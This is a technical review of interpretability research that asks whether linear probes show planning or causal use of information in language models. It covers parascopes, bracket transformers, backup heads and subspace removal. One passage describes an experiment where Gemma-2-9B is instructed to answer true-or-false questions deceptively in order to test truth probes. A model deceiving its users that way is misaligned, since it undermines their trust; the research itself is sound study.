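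The content of the next paragraph is harder to recover. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct it from the activations at the blank line before it. In one method, they copied these activations from Llama-3.2-3B into a run on an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to an embedding, a vector that summarises the meaning of a text, and converted the embedding back into words. With either method, the result resembled the real paragraph about as closely as a continuation written from the paragraph's first five tokens. With the linear map, 76 per cent of the reconstructions were at least in a related subject area, compared with 4 per cent for text written from an empty prompt. Only 3 per cent of the reconstructions shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph.

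Pochinkov and colleagues used an intervention to find out which layers mattered. Their two prompts asked for a paragraph on cleaning the house, followed by one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. They took the activations at the blank line between the paragraphs, combined the lower layers from one run with the upper layers from the other, and let the model continue from an empty prompt with these activations inserted. Layers 25 to 35 of 42, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the network, had the most influence on the topic. This is better evidence than the peak of a probe's curve, because the activations determined what the model wrote. But the empty prompt gave the model no other information about the topic, whereas in the original run it could still attend to the words "monster trucks" in the instruction.

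For answers that take several steps to work out, Xu and colleagues found a very short planning horizon. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes an activation from any point in a model's written reasoning and predicts the final answer, each of the next eight tokens or the total length. One task was parity, where the model has to say whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks to make planning as likely as possible. In the layer they focused on, three quarters of the way up each network, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability jumped to 0.94 in Qwen and 0.97 in the smaller model. The prompt contained the whole sequence, so the answer was determined long before the probe could predict it.

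On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, Tele-Lens could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. These predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it wasn't allowed to reason. Xu's team therefore describe the early signal as a "gist" rather than a worked-out plan.

Probe accuracy declines similarly for longer sequences of actions. In the grid-navigation study, the best probe predicted one move correctly in 66 per cent of cases, but all of the next five moves in only 7.3 per cent. Activations from after the model had reasoned gave the best predictions of a single move, while activations from before it reasoned gave the best predictions of five or more. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider route towards the immediate move.

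Dong's team found a different pattern when they applied their probes during a response. Accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They propose that the model starts with an overview, then concentrates on local wording. But the team had trained these probes on prompt activations, and the probes may simply have worked less well on activations from the middle of a response.

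The coding agents show the longest horizon. Silva's team trained probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps later, and report that they can read the outcome of future edits about 25 steps ahead.

| Study | Model | Target | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Several, 7–8B | Six attributes of the response | Middle, late or nearly all, by attribute | Above chance for all six |
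| *How Much is Left?* | Three, 7–8B | Length of the response | All read together | 0.57–0.88 of baseline error |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Next paragraph | 60–80% of depth, from swapping layers in a 42-layer model | Like seeing about five tokens |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Parity answer | 48 of 64 | Probability 0.51 before the last digit, 0.94 after |
| Grid navigation | GPT-OSS-20B | Next moves | 7, 15 and 23 tested | 66% for one move, 7.3% for five |
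| Silva and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2 | Whether later code passes its tests | Middle layers best for current code | AUROC 0.77–0.82 now, 0.55–0.65 after 25 steps |

### A predictable future need not be planned

None of these results establishes planning by itself, for the reason Hanna and Ameisen give with their even-number example. Suppose the model in that example adds two to the last number it wrote. If the current number is n, the number ten steps later is n + 20. A linear probe that can read n from an activation can therefore predict the later number by adding 20 to its constant term. The probe would be right every time, even though the activation represents only the current number.

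The probe in this example is as simple as a probe can be, so limiting a probe's size or making it predict all the steps at once doesn't stop it from computing the future from the present when a simple rule connects them.

Several of the studies include similar cases. The most accurate length predictions in *How Much is Left?* came from prompts that asked the model to count down from a given number. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for guessing the median. The prompt, rather than the model, determines the length of a countdown. Probes trained on counting did worse than guessing the median in all 22 tests on natural-language tasks, while probes trained on those tasks did better than guessing the median in 10 of 18 tests on counting. Presumably the counting probes had learned to decode numbers rather than a general estimate of length.

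The parity task shows that a model's upcoming text can be predictable even when its answer is not. The smaller model's reasoning on this task has a regular format, and the Tele-Lens probe could predict its tokens further ahead than on most other tasks. Over the same stretch of text, the probe could not predict the answer. It could also predict the length of the reasoning, but Xu's team attribute this to the length of the input, since a longer sequence takes longer to count. On a task where the length depended on the path between two points in a graph, the correlation between predicted and actual length was weak.

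In the grid world, how impressive 7.3 per cent is depends on the baseline. Guessing at random among four moves gets five in a row right about 0.1 per cent of the time. If a probe has read only that the goal is somewhere below and to the right, guessing between the two sensible moves at each step gets all five right about 3 per cent of the time. Walls and the tendency of routes to repeat the same move complicate the calculation, but a fair baseline would be well above 0.1 per cent.

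The coding result is the most vulnerable. Each label describes the program after an edit and stays the same until the next edit. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe that reads the current state would therefore score above chance at 25 steps without any information about future edits. So would a probe that detects easy tasks, which might explain why the scores level off and remain slightly above chance even 50 steps ahead. Silva's team compared their probes with ones trained on shuffled labels, but this comparison cannot rule out either explanation. A more informative test would use only steps where the label changes between the current step and the predicted one. The team does not claim that the agent uses the information the probes read.

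### Swapping the animal

Dong's team say a model does what they call response planning if attributes of its response can be predicted better than chance. Hanna and Ameisen tested this kind of prediction for one of the six attributes, the animal in a story. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal, and kept the stories that contained one of the four most common animals. A small MLP probe on the last prompt token predicted the animal fairly well in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B, and less well in the other models.

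They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced the activations at the last prompt token, at every layer, with those from the second prompt. This replaced any information about the animal that the probe had read at that token with information about the second animal. If that information determined the choice, the model should have written about the second animal. In every model tested, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

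Even the small effect may not be specific. The animal changed to another animal in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. If the patch merely disturbed the model, making it switch at random to one of the other three common animals, about a third of those changes would match the second prompt. The two upper limits are compatible with that but don't prove it. Llama-3-8B, the only one of these models that Dong's team had also studied, responded more strongly than the others.

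The experiment has a gap, which Hanna and Ameisen partly acknowledge. If several representations contribute to the choice, an experimenter would have to change all of them. The patch left the rest of the first prompt intact, so the model could have taken the animal from there, or chosen it again a few words later. The result is therefore evidence that the model does not store a binding decision at the last prompt token, but it does not rule out a plan held elsewhere.

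Their other argument doesn't depend on patching. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" had darted into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" did not prepare for it. A model could write such a sentence without choosing the animal until it reached the noun. It would then fail the backward condition for planning even if the patch had worked perfectly.

### Measuring shared information without a probe

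Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object to probes for a different reason. A probe's loss depends on the scale and complexity of its target, so it is a poor measure of how much information an activation contains. They report that it need not track the true amount even in simple controlled settings. Their alternative is mutual information, which for two sets of codes A and B is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

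where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the two are independent, and grows as knowing one narrows down the other. The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks, used 256 codes for the prompt's activations and 64 for the last-layer activation of each later token, and counted how often each pair occurred together.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt codes shared with later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token, but on a path-finding task it stayed high. When the route had two intermediate nodes, the prompt codes shared more information with the second than with the first. Ustaomeroglu's team compare this to a person working backwards from the goal, but the design of the graphs allows a simpler explanation. The goal has only two neighbours, both on correct routes, while the start has at least four,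 so the last node before the goal is easier to identify from the list of edges. The team also mention this lower uncertainty.

If a model counts in twos from different starting points, its early activations share a lot of information with its later ones, whether or not it looks ahead. Mutual information therefore doesn't resolve the even-number objection, and the researchers don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

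A predictable output cannot explain one of the researchers' results, because the result concerns a route the model never wrote. Each graph had two correct routes, and the researchers examined the one the model had not chosen. With standard training, the prompt codes shared 7.6 times as much information with this route as with a decoy that led elsewhere. On longer routes the ratio was only 1.45. The model could still produce this difference by merely marking nodes close to the goal, which would take far less computation than comparing two complete routes.

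### What defenders of probing can answer

Some defenders can reply that they claimed only decodability. Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at a given scale if content at that scale is decodable before the model generates it, and they leave the mechanism open. This definition is consistent, but it implies that a model counting in twos plans indefinitely far ahead, which isn't what most readers will understand by "planning".

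A probe can fail even when the future is predictable in principle. The answer to a parity problem follows from the prompt, yet Tele-Lens could not read it until the model had finished counting. The probe's score seems to have tracked what the model had worked out so far. Consistent with this, the models did little better than chance on parity when they had to answer without reasoning. Still, a probe's failure does not show that the model lacks the answer, because the model could hold it in a form that the probe can't read.

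Defenders can also subtract what a words-only baseline achieves. On a set of school maths problems, guessing the median answer length for Llama-3.1-8B gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A baseline using only the words and length of the prompt reduced this to 50.5, and the probe in *How Much is Left?* reduced it to 42.3. No method could have reached zero, because the lengths of repeated answers to the same question varied by 30 to 35 tokens. Half of the probe's improvement thus came from surface features. The other half suggests that the model had computed something relevant to length, but this could be the difficulty of the problem rather than a length it had settled on.

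The same study found that the probe's estimate of remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" mid-answer, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without that word. The rise looks like the model revising a plan, but the researchers point out that the probe may simply have given weight to that word.

Studying a model's mistakes can help with some of these difficulties, because the prompt does not specify where the model will go wrong. In the grid-navigation study, the researchers took moves that were wrong on the real grid and checked them against the map that their probe had decoded. On average, 58 per cent of these moves were optimal on the decoded map, so the agent may have been choosing sensible moves based on an inaccurate map of its surroundings. In an open grid, though, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so a random move would pass this check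 fairly often. The 58 per cent figure would be more informative if it were compared with the rate for random moves.

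## Why information that can be read may not be used

A model's output may not depend on the information a probe reads, even if the model itself computed that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

### A network with two idle units

The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output weights are 0, 1 and 0:

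output = 0 × (i + j) + 1 × (i + j + k) + 0 × k

For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe that copies the first unit reads i + j perfectly for every input, and a probe that copies the third reads k. Together, the probes suggest that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum.

We can test this by replacing one unit at a time with its value for another input, (4, 5, 6), which gives units of 9, 15 and 6.

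| Change | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 9, 4 | 9 |
| First unit replaced | 9, 9, 4 | 9 |
| Third unit replaced | 5, 9, 6 | 9 |
| Second unit replaced | 5, 15, 4 | 15 |

Changing the first unit from 5 to 9 leaves the output at 9, because only the second unit affects the output. If the network added the third number to the first unit, the change would give 9 + 4 = 13.

A probe's weights can also mislead. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on all three units to predict the total. The second unit is the sum of the other two, so weights of (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both predict the total perfectly. Regularisation favours small weights, so a lightly regularised probe would learn weights close to (1/3, 2/3, 1/3). It would therefore give weight to the first and third units, which have no effect on the output, even though the total it predicts is the same quantity that the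 network outputs.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of this in Gemma-2-9B after instructing it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations at layer 20 into features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the direction of a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. On held-out statements the first two figures were closer, at 12 and 8.5 per cent. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some influence on the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features had the most.

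Geiger's team set their network's weights by hand, so their example shows only that information can be readable without being used. In trained transformers, this happens for several reasons.

### Where unused information comes from

Some unused information is left over from earlier computation, because it stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. The model computes the scores for the next token from the final position alone, so after the last attention layer, information at earlier positions can't affect those scores, though probes can still read it. Even at the final position, a probe may read a property long after the layer where changing it has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. A probe on the full activation at the last input token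 was perfect at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

Attention also copies information about the context to positions where later computation doesn't use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace some of this to transformers applying the same weights at every position. For example, attention heads that look up the subject of a sentence at the verb may also do so at other words, where the result is useless. They call this circuit sharing.

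Rofin's team tested the idea on a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes read these squares less well than the others, but better than chance. The researchers then retrained the model and measured which parts of the training signal had produced each feature. For the irrelevant squares, the contribution from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero. Circuit sharing contributed the most, followed by pre-caching, in which a model learns to store information at one position because later positions will attend to it.

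The model uses pre-cached information at later tokens, so a researcher who measures only the effect on the next token could miss that use. This is a particular danger in studies of planning.

A third cause is that a probe may detect a property that is only correlated with the one it is meant to find. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for parts of speech may detect how common a word is. For planning, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) describes a "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, in which features that help with the next token also happen to be informative about later ones. A probe could then predict later tokens even though the model had done nothing to prepare for them. The study found little such preparation, called pre-caching, in models the size of GPT-2, but more in larger ones.

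Rofin's team tested whether later tokens can be read from Gemma 2 2B because the model prepares for them, or because features it uses to predict the next token also happen to carry information about later ones, known as breadcrumbs. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. They also zeroed each feature in turn and compared its effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. If the model's preparation makes later tokens readable, the maps should rely most on features whose effects come later. The correlation between the maps' reliance on a feature and how much its effect came later was negative at every distance, which the researchers consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But they trained the maps on general text, so an average over all positions could hide preparation at a few, such as the end of a line of verse.

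### Bracket depth

It is hard to show that a language model doesn't use a piece of information, because nobody knows exactly what the task requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. Depth is a different property, the number of brackets currently open regardless of type. In the example, it is 3 after the third symbol.

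In the main model, which handled 20 types of bracket, a linear probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. The researchers then removed the direction that the probe had found, a simple form of amnesic probing. In four models trained on harder bracket languages, where depth was also decodable, this did not lower accuracy. The result was similar for distance, which measures how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure. Removing the two dimensions that best encoded distance did not lower accuracy, whereas removing two random dimensions lowered it by 20 percentage points on average.

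The models do depend on a single attention link. At a closing bracket, the head in the second layer puts about 98 per cent or more of its attention weight on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 97 points in the harder models, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points.

These results don't quite show that the models ignore depth and distance. The probes read the last layer's output, after attention has finished, so removing a property there can only show whether the final output step needs it. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses this information. A comparison with random directions would make that conclusion more convincing, because the largest of these tests removed 32 of the model's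 64 dimensions.

The accuracy measure also covers only whether the model closes a distant bracket with the right type. Depth doesn't determine the type, but it does determine when a string may end and when the model must close a bracket because the string has reached the maximum depth, and the models may use depth for those predictions. The safest conclusion is that the last step in choosing a bracket's type doesn't depend on the depth that the probe reads.

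### A staged calculation that the causal tests do not find

In the bracket study, depth was never a plausible way to choose a bracket's type. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a more tempting case, in which probes found the intermediate steps of a correct method. They trained transformers with ten layers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit at position D, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

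⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and mod B means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 200 in base 6 is 532, so the digit at position 1 is 3. The formula gives 200 / 6 = 33.3, which rounds down to 33, and 33 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 6.

The three models the researchers trained averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on unseen combinations of number and base. Linear probes suggested that the models followed the formula. At the token for D, which comes after N and B in the prompt, a probe predicted Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 after layer 0, the first layer. R² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts, and 1 is perfect. Probes predicted the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96 at the same token around layer 2, and the answer with an R² of 0.94 at the output positions near the end of the network. A linear model given only N, B and D had an R² of between 0.25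 and 0.50, so the probes weren't just reading the inputs.

To find out what the output positions take from the D token, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that these positions read there with those from another prompt. Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 (D) of 200 (N) in base 6 (B), and the other prompt has 150 instead of 200. Dividing by 6 then gives a quotient of 25 instead of 33. If the output positions read the quotient from the D token, the answer should change from 3 to 1, the remainder when 25 is divided by 6. The models always gave the original answer when the prompts differed only in N or only in B, but they gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases when the prompts differed only in D. The output positions therefore take only which digit to report from the D token, even though the quotient can be read there.

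Blocking attention gave a consistent result. Accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent when the output positions could not attend to the D token in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 73 per cent when they could not attend to it in the first two layers. The researchers also searched for a small set of attention links that could do most of the task. They found that N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes, and the models combine them there.

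Darade and Thorat did not analyse how the output positions combine the three numbers, and this step could still involve something like the formula. Their experiments rule out only the staged route through the D token that the probes suggested.

The probes may have been so accurate partly because of the network's architecture. In some cases, probes read the intermediate quantities nearly as well from untrained networks with random weights. A random network mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can often combine these mixtures to recover the quantity. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. Another possible explanation is circuit sharing, in which the calculations that the models need at the output positions also run at the D token.

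High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses the information, even when the probed quantities are the steps of a working method and appear in the right order. Larger models also show this gap between accuracy and use, though not consistently. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions that encode relations between broader and narrower concepts also control the words a model predicts. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions scored relatively well on both accuracy and influence over predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they were often reasonably accurate but had little influence.

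### Sites that matter although a probe reads little

A probe for the model's answer can also fail at a site that the model uses to compute it. Suppose one site contains a random bit a, another contains a random bit b, and the model has to report whether they differ. The probe does no better than guessing at either site, because knowing one bit doesn't help predict whether the two differ. Yet changing either bit always changes the answer. A linear probe can also fail at a site that contains the whole answer, if the model encodes it nonlinearly.

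Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a single network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, until it made no errors on test images. The network divides each image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token.

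They then took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a copy without B. In the middle layers, replacing A's activation in the one-object run with its activation from the two-object run changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse replacement changed it from 2 to 1. Since A looks the same in both images, its activation must have described more than A. Yet linear probes on object tokens in those layers recovered little about the total. In the last layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90 per cent accurate, but replacing those tokens' activations had no effect.

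The CLS token had a similar delay. Probes could read the count from it with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers attention is still adding information from the image patches to CLS, which overrides whatever the experimenter put there.

The weak probe scores in the middle layers may partly reflect the choice of test. The probe had to pick the exact total from ten possibilities, while the replacement only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. A rough signal that other objects are present would be enough to move the answer, but not to identify the exact total. Consistent with this explanation, replacing the activation of a lone rectangle with that of a rectangle from an image with three objects raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The probes were also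 trained on only about 750 images, with 768 numbers in each activation, so more data might have raised their scores.

Either way, a researcher who used these probes to decide where to intervene would have skipped the middle-layer object tokens even though they affect the answer, so low probe accuracy doesn't show that a site is irrelevant.

### Copies and failed interventions

If a model has the same information in several places, changing it in only one place may have no effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so testing the rocks one at a time suggests that neither broke it.

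If a network outputs 1 when at least one of two units is 1, and both units are 1, the output changes only if both are set to 0. When both are 0, setting either to 1 changes the output. Mueller therefore recommends that researchers insert information where it is missing, as well as remove it where it is present, and that they test components in groups.

Philosophers call the case of the two rocks overdetermination. In a related case, pre-emption, the second cause acts only if the first fails. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found pre-emption in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. In one example of pre-emption, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another increases its effect to compensate.

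The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads help to write that name. The correct name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one on average, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong's team also prove that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant one in any test that examines heads one at a time in the intact model.

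Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the backups switch on. They argue that these components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and oppose it less when the signal weakens. To test this, they changed the signal's strength in steps while four models judged whether statements were true. Most of the components responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on should respond only after the change reaches some threshold. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task also responded roughly in proportion. If they are right, a small effect doesn't imply that the model holds a second copy of the information, but the effect of removing a component would still understate its contribution.

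Redundancy can arise even in tiny networks. Sharma's team trained four transformers to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information also travelled through a link in the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both links.

A 2016 experiment on mice, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), provides a parallel that involves planning. The mice had to wait before making a movement, and activity in both halves of the brain predicted the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, apparently with help from the other half, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the end of the wait. If they had silenced only one half,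 they might have concluded that its preparatory activity was unnecessary. Hanna and Ameisen's animal experiment on language models, which changed only the last prompt token, has the same limitation.

An experimenter can also miss an effect by recording only the model's final choice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) constructs a model that scores two answers. The scores are 0 and −2 when the first answer is correct, and 0 and −1 when the second is. The model always chooses the first answer because it has the higher score, so the choice doesn't reveal which answer is correct, but the second score does. Swapping the information about which answer is correct would change the second score but not the choice, so it is better to record the scores as well.

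A failed intervention is more informative if the researchers changed every site where a probe could read the information, tried inserting it as well as removing it, and measured effects on later tokens. But they can't test every combination of sites, because even 400 sites form 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million groups of three. Gong's team run fewer tests by removing a known set of important heads and then checking which other heads, called backups, start to matter. In GPT-2's name task, this separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Researchers must already know the main heads to use this approach, and nobody has identified them for most kinds of planning.

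## Removing or adding a direction to test what the probe found

A linear probe for two classes uses a single direction, so researchers can remove that direction from the activation, or add more of it, and then run the remaining layers as usual. If the output changes, later layers depend on something along that direction.

### Two operations on one vector

Let d be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. Removing d from an activation h gives

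h' = h − (h·d)d

The number h·d is the projection, which measures how far h lies along d. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). The projection is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the new activation is

(5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

After the removal, every activation has zero projection on the direction d, so the probe gives all of them the same score. To remove several directions at once, researchers use h' = h − UᵀUh, where the rows of U are perpendicular vectors of length one.

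Steering adds a fixed vector instead:

h' = h + αd

With α = 2, the example becomes (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6), and the projection rises from 3 to 5.

The effect on the output depends on which directions later components read. A component that reads along r = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d, receives 4 both before and after either operation. A component that reads along d receives 3 at first, 0 after the removal and 5 after steering.

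If removing d lowers accuracy, the model's performance on that task depends on something along d, though this could be a property that only correlates with the probe's labels. If removal has no effect, the model may still use the property through other directions or at other sites. Removal also sets the projection to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If projections normally range from 2 to 4, removal creates an activation that doesn't normally occur, and setting the projection to its average may be a fairer test.

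Steering shows only whether later layers respond to d. They may respond to a projection of 5 onto d even if no ordinary prompt produces one, so successful steering is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

### Random directions, strength and fluency

Any large enough change to an activation can alter the output, so researchers repeat the intervention with random directions. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared their steering vector with 20 random vectors of the same length, because single random vectors had proved unreliable. They also chose the best α for each random vector, as they had for the steering vector.

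When a direction is removed, it should be compared with random directions that take away equally much of the activation. Matching their length is not enough, because activations extend further along some directions than others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* uses this control in Chameleon-7B, where it tests the difference between the average vector for text tokens and the average for image tokens. Removing this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a text-only navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6. The comparison with random directions used removal from the first eight layers. Removing the real direction lowered navigation accuracy by 15.2 points more than logic accuracy, while the average difference for the random directions was −1.9 points.

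Researchers also need to test a range of values for the strength α. If α is too small, nothing changes even if the model uses the direction, and if it is too large, performance drops on every task. Researchers can also vary the strength of a removal by subtracting only part of the projection. For models where full removal affected too much else, the vision study used the smallest strength that gave a stable, selective effect. The researchers chose the strength using 125 examples and checked it by measuring the effect on 125 others.

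Testing a range of strengths also makes a failure more informative. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that clearly separated addition from subtraction in expressions such as (a + b) × c. Adding it did not make the model switch operations. Quirke accepted this negative result only because at least one strength had measurably changed the output without making the answers worse when the added direction matched the requested operation.

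Finally, a changed answer may just mean that the model has stopped working. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted an effect only if the model still replied "True" or "False", and checked that its next-token probabilities had changed little overall. When the model writes free text, researchers need to check that the output is still fluent and that answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

### Amnesic probing

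Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg introduced amnesic probing in 2021. They removed the information that a probe reads and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe can find the property in the remaining directions. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, therefore trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what is left.

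Tiwari and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the task. They add that later work required such interventions to be complete, so that the property is gone, and selective, so that other information survives. These requirements conflict, because removing more directions makes the erasure more complete but also more likely to destroy other information.

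### Searching for the directions that control the answer

Probe training looks for directions that predict a label. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for directions that control the output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and exchanges part of the activation:

h' = h + RᵀR(g − h)

Here h comes from the prompt the model is answering, g comes from the other prompt, and R has k perpendicular rows of length one. In the two-dimensional example, let d be the only row of R and g = (0, 5), whose projection onto d is 4. The exchange changes h's projection from 3 to 4 and gives (5.6, 0.8). The part of h perpendicular to d doesn't change.

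The search starts from a random R and adjusts it until the exchange makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The model's weights don't change. Steele and colleagues used this method on texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." In Qwen2.5-3B, exchanging a subspace of at most four dimensions was enough to control which colour the model named.

An exchange is a stricter test than a removal because it has to produce a particular new answer. Far more changes would make a model wrong about the cup than would make it name the colour from the painting.

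### Day of the year

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared a probe's directions with ones found by a search at the same layer. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June, which it answered correctly 42 per cent of the time. Their probe predicted the day of the year at layer 1, the second of 26, with an R² of 0.98. Its targets were the sine and cosine of the day's position in the yearly cycle, so that 31 December and 1 January count as neighbours.

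The model lost 0.6 points of accuracy when the researchers removed the probe's directions, and all 42 points when they removed a learned four-dimensional subspace. They also tried other subspaces and measured the angle between each one and the learned subspace.

| Subspace removed | Accuracy lost, in points | Mean angle to learned subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 87.6° expected |
| Probe | 0.6 | 87.9° |
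| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.0 | 88.1° |
| Directions to which the loss is most sensitive | 6 | 85.3° |
| Differences between average activations for different dates | 18.5 | 87.3° |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 18.5 | 86.7° |
| Learned by the search | 42 | 0° |

Two subspaces have several angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Fadnavis and colleagues call the average of these angles the readout-mediator angle. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, the expected average is about arccos √(k/d), which for k = 4 and d = 2,304 is arccos(1/24), or 87.6°. The probe was therefore no closer to the learned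 subspace than a random subspace would be.

The best direction for a linear probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and c is their covariance with the label. The direction whose removal most damages the output depends on the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Probe training never uses that gradient, so the two directions have no general reason to coincide.

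The contrast held in three other models, with up to 9 billion parameters. Removing a learned subspace reduced accuracy from 44–51 per cent to 0–6 per cent, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the contrast also appeared on single-digit addition and on a task about moving along a number line. In Pythia-1.4B, probes could read the day of the year with an R² of 0.96 before the model had any training, so some of what such probes read comes from the date tokens.

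### What the removal does and doesn't establish

The result is convincing evidence that the model barely needs the probe's directions at that site, but the model may still need the information. An appendix appears to place the removal at the token just before the answer. If so, the dates remained intact at their own tokens, where later attention heads could read them.

The learned subspace is harder to interpret. The researchers call their method DAS, but they did not train the subspace by exchanging it between prompts. They seem to have trained it to do as much damage as possible when removed. The paper describes the objective inconsistently, and in some places the search minimises the loss after the removal, but such a search should not have found a subspace whose removal destroys performance. A subspace optimised this way will almost always do more harm than a random one. This one also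 removed 19 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 4 per cent for random subspaces.

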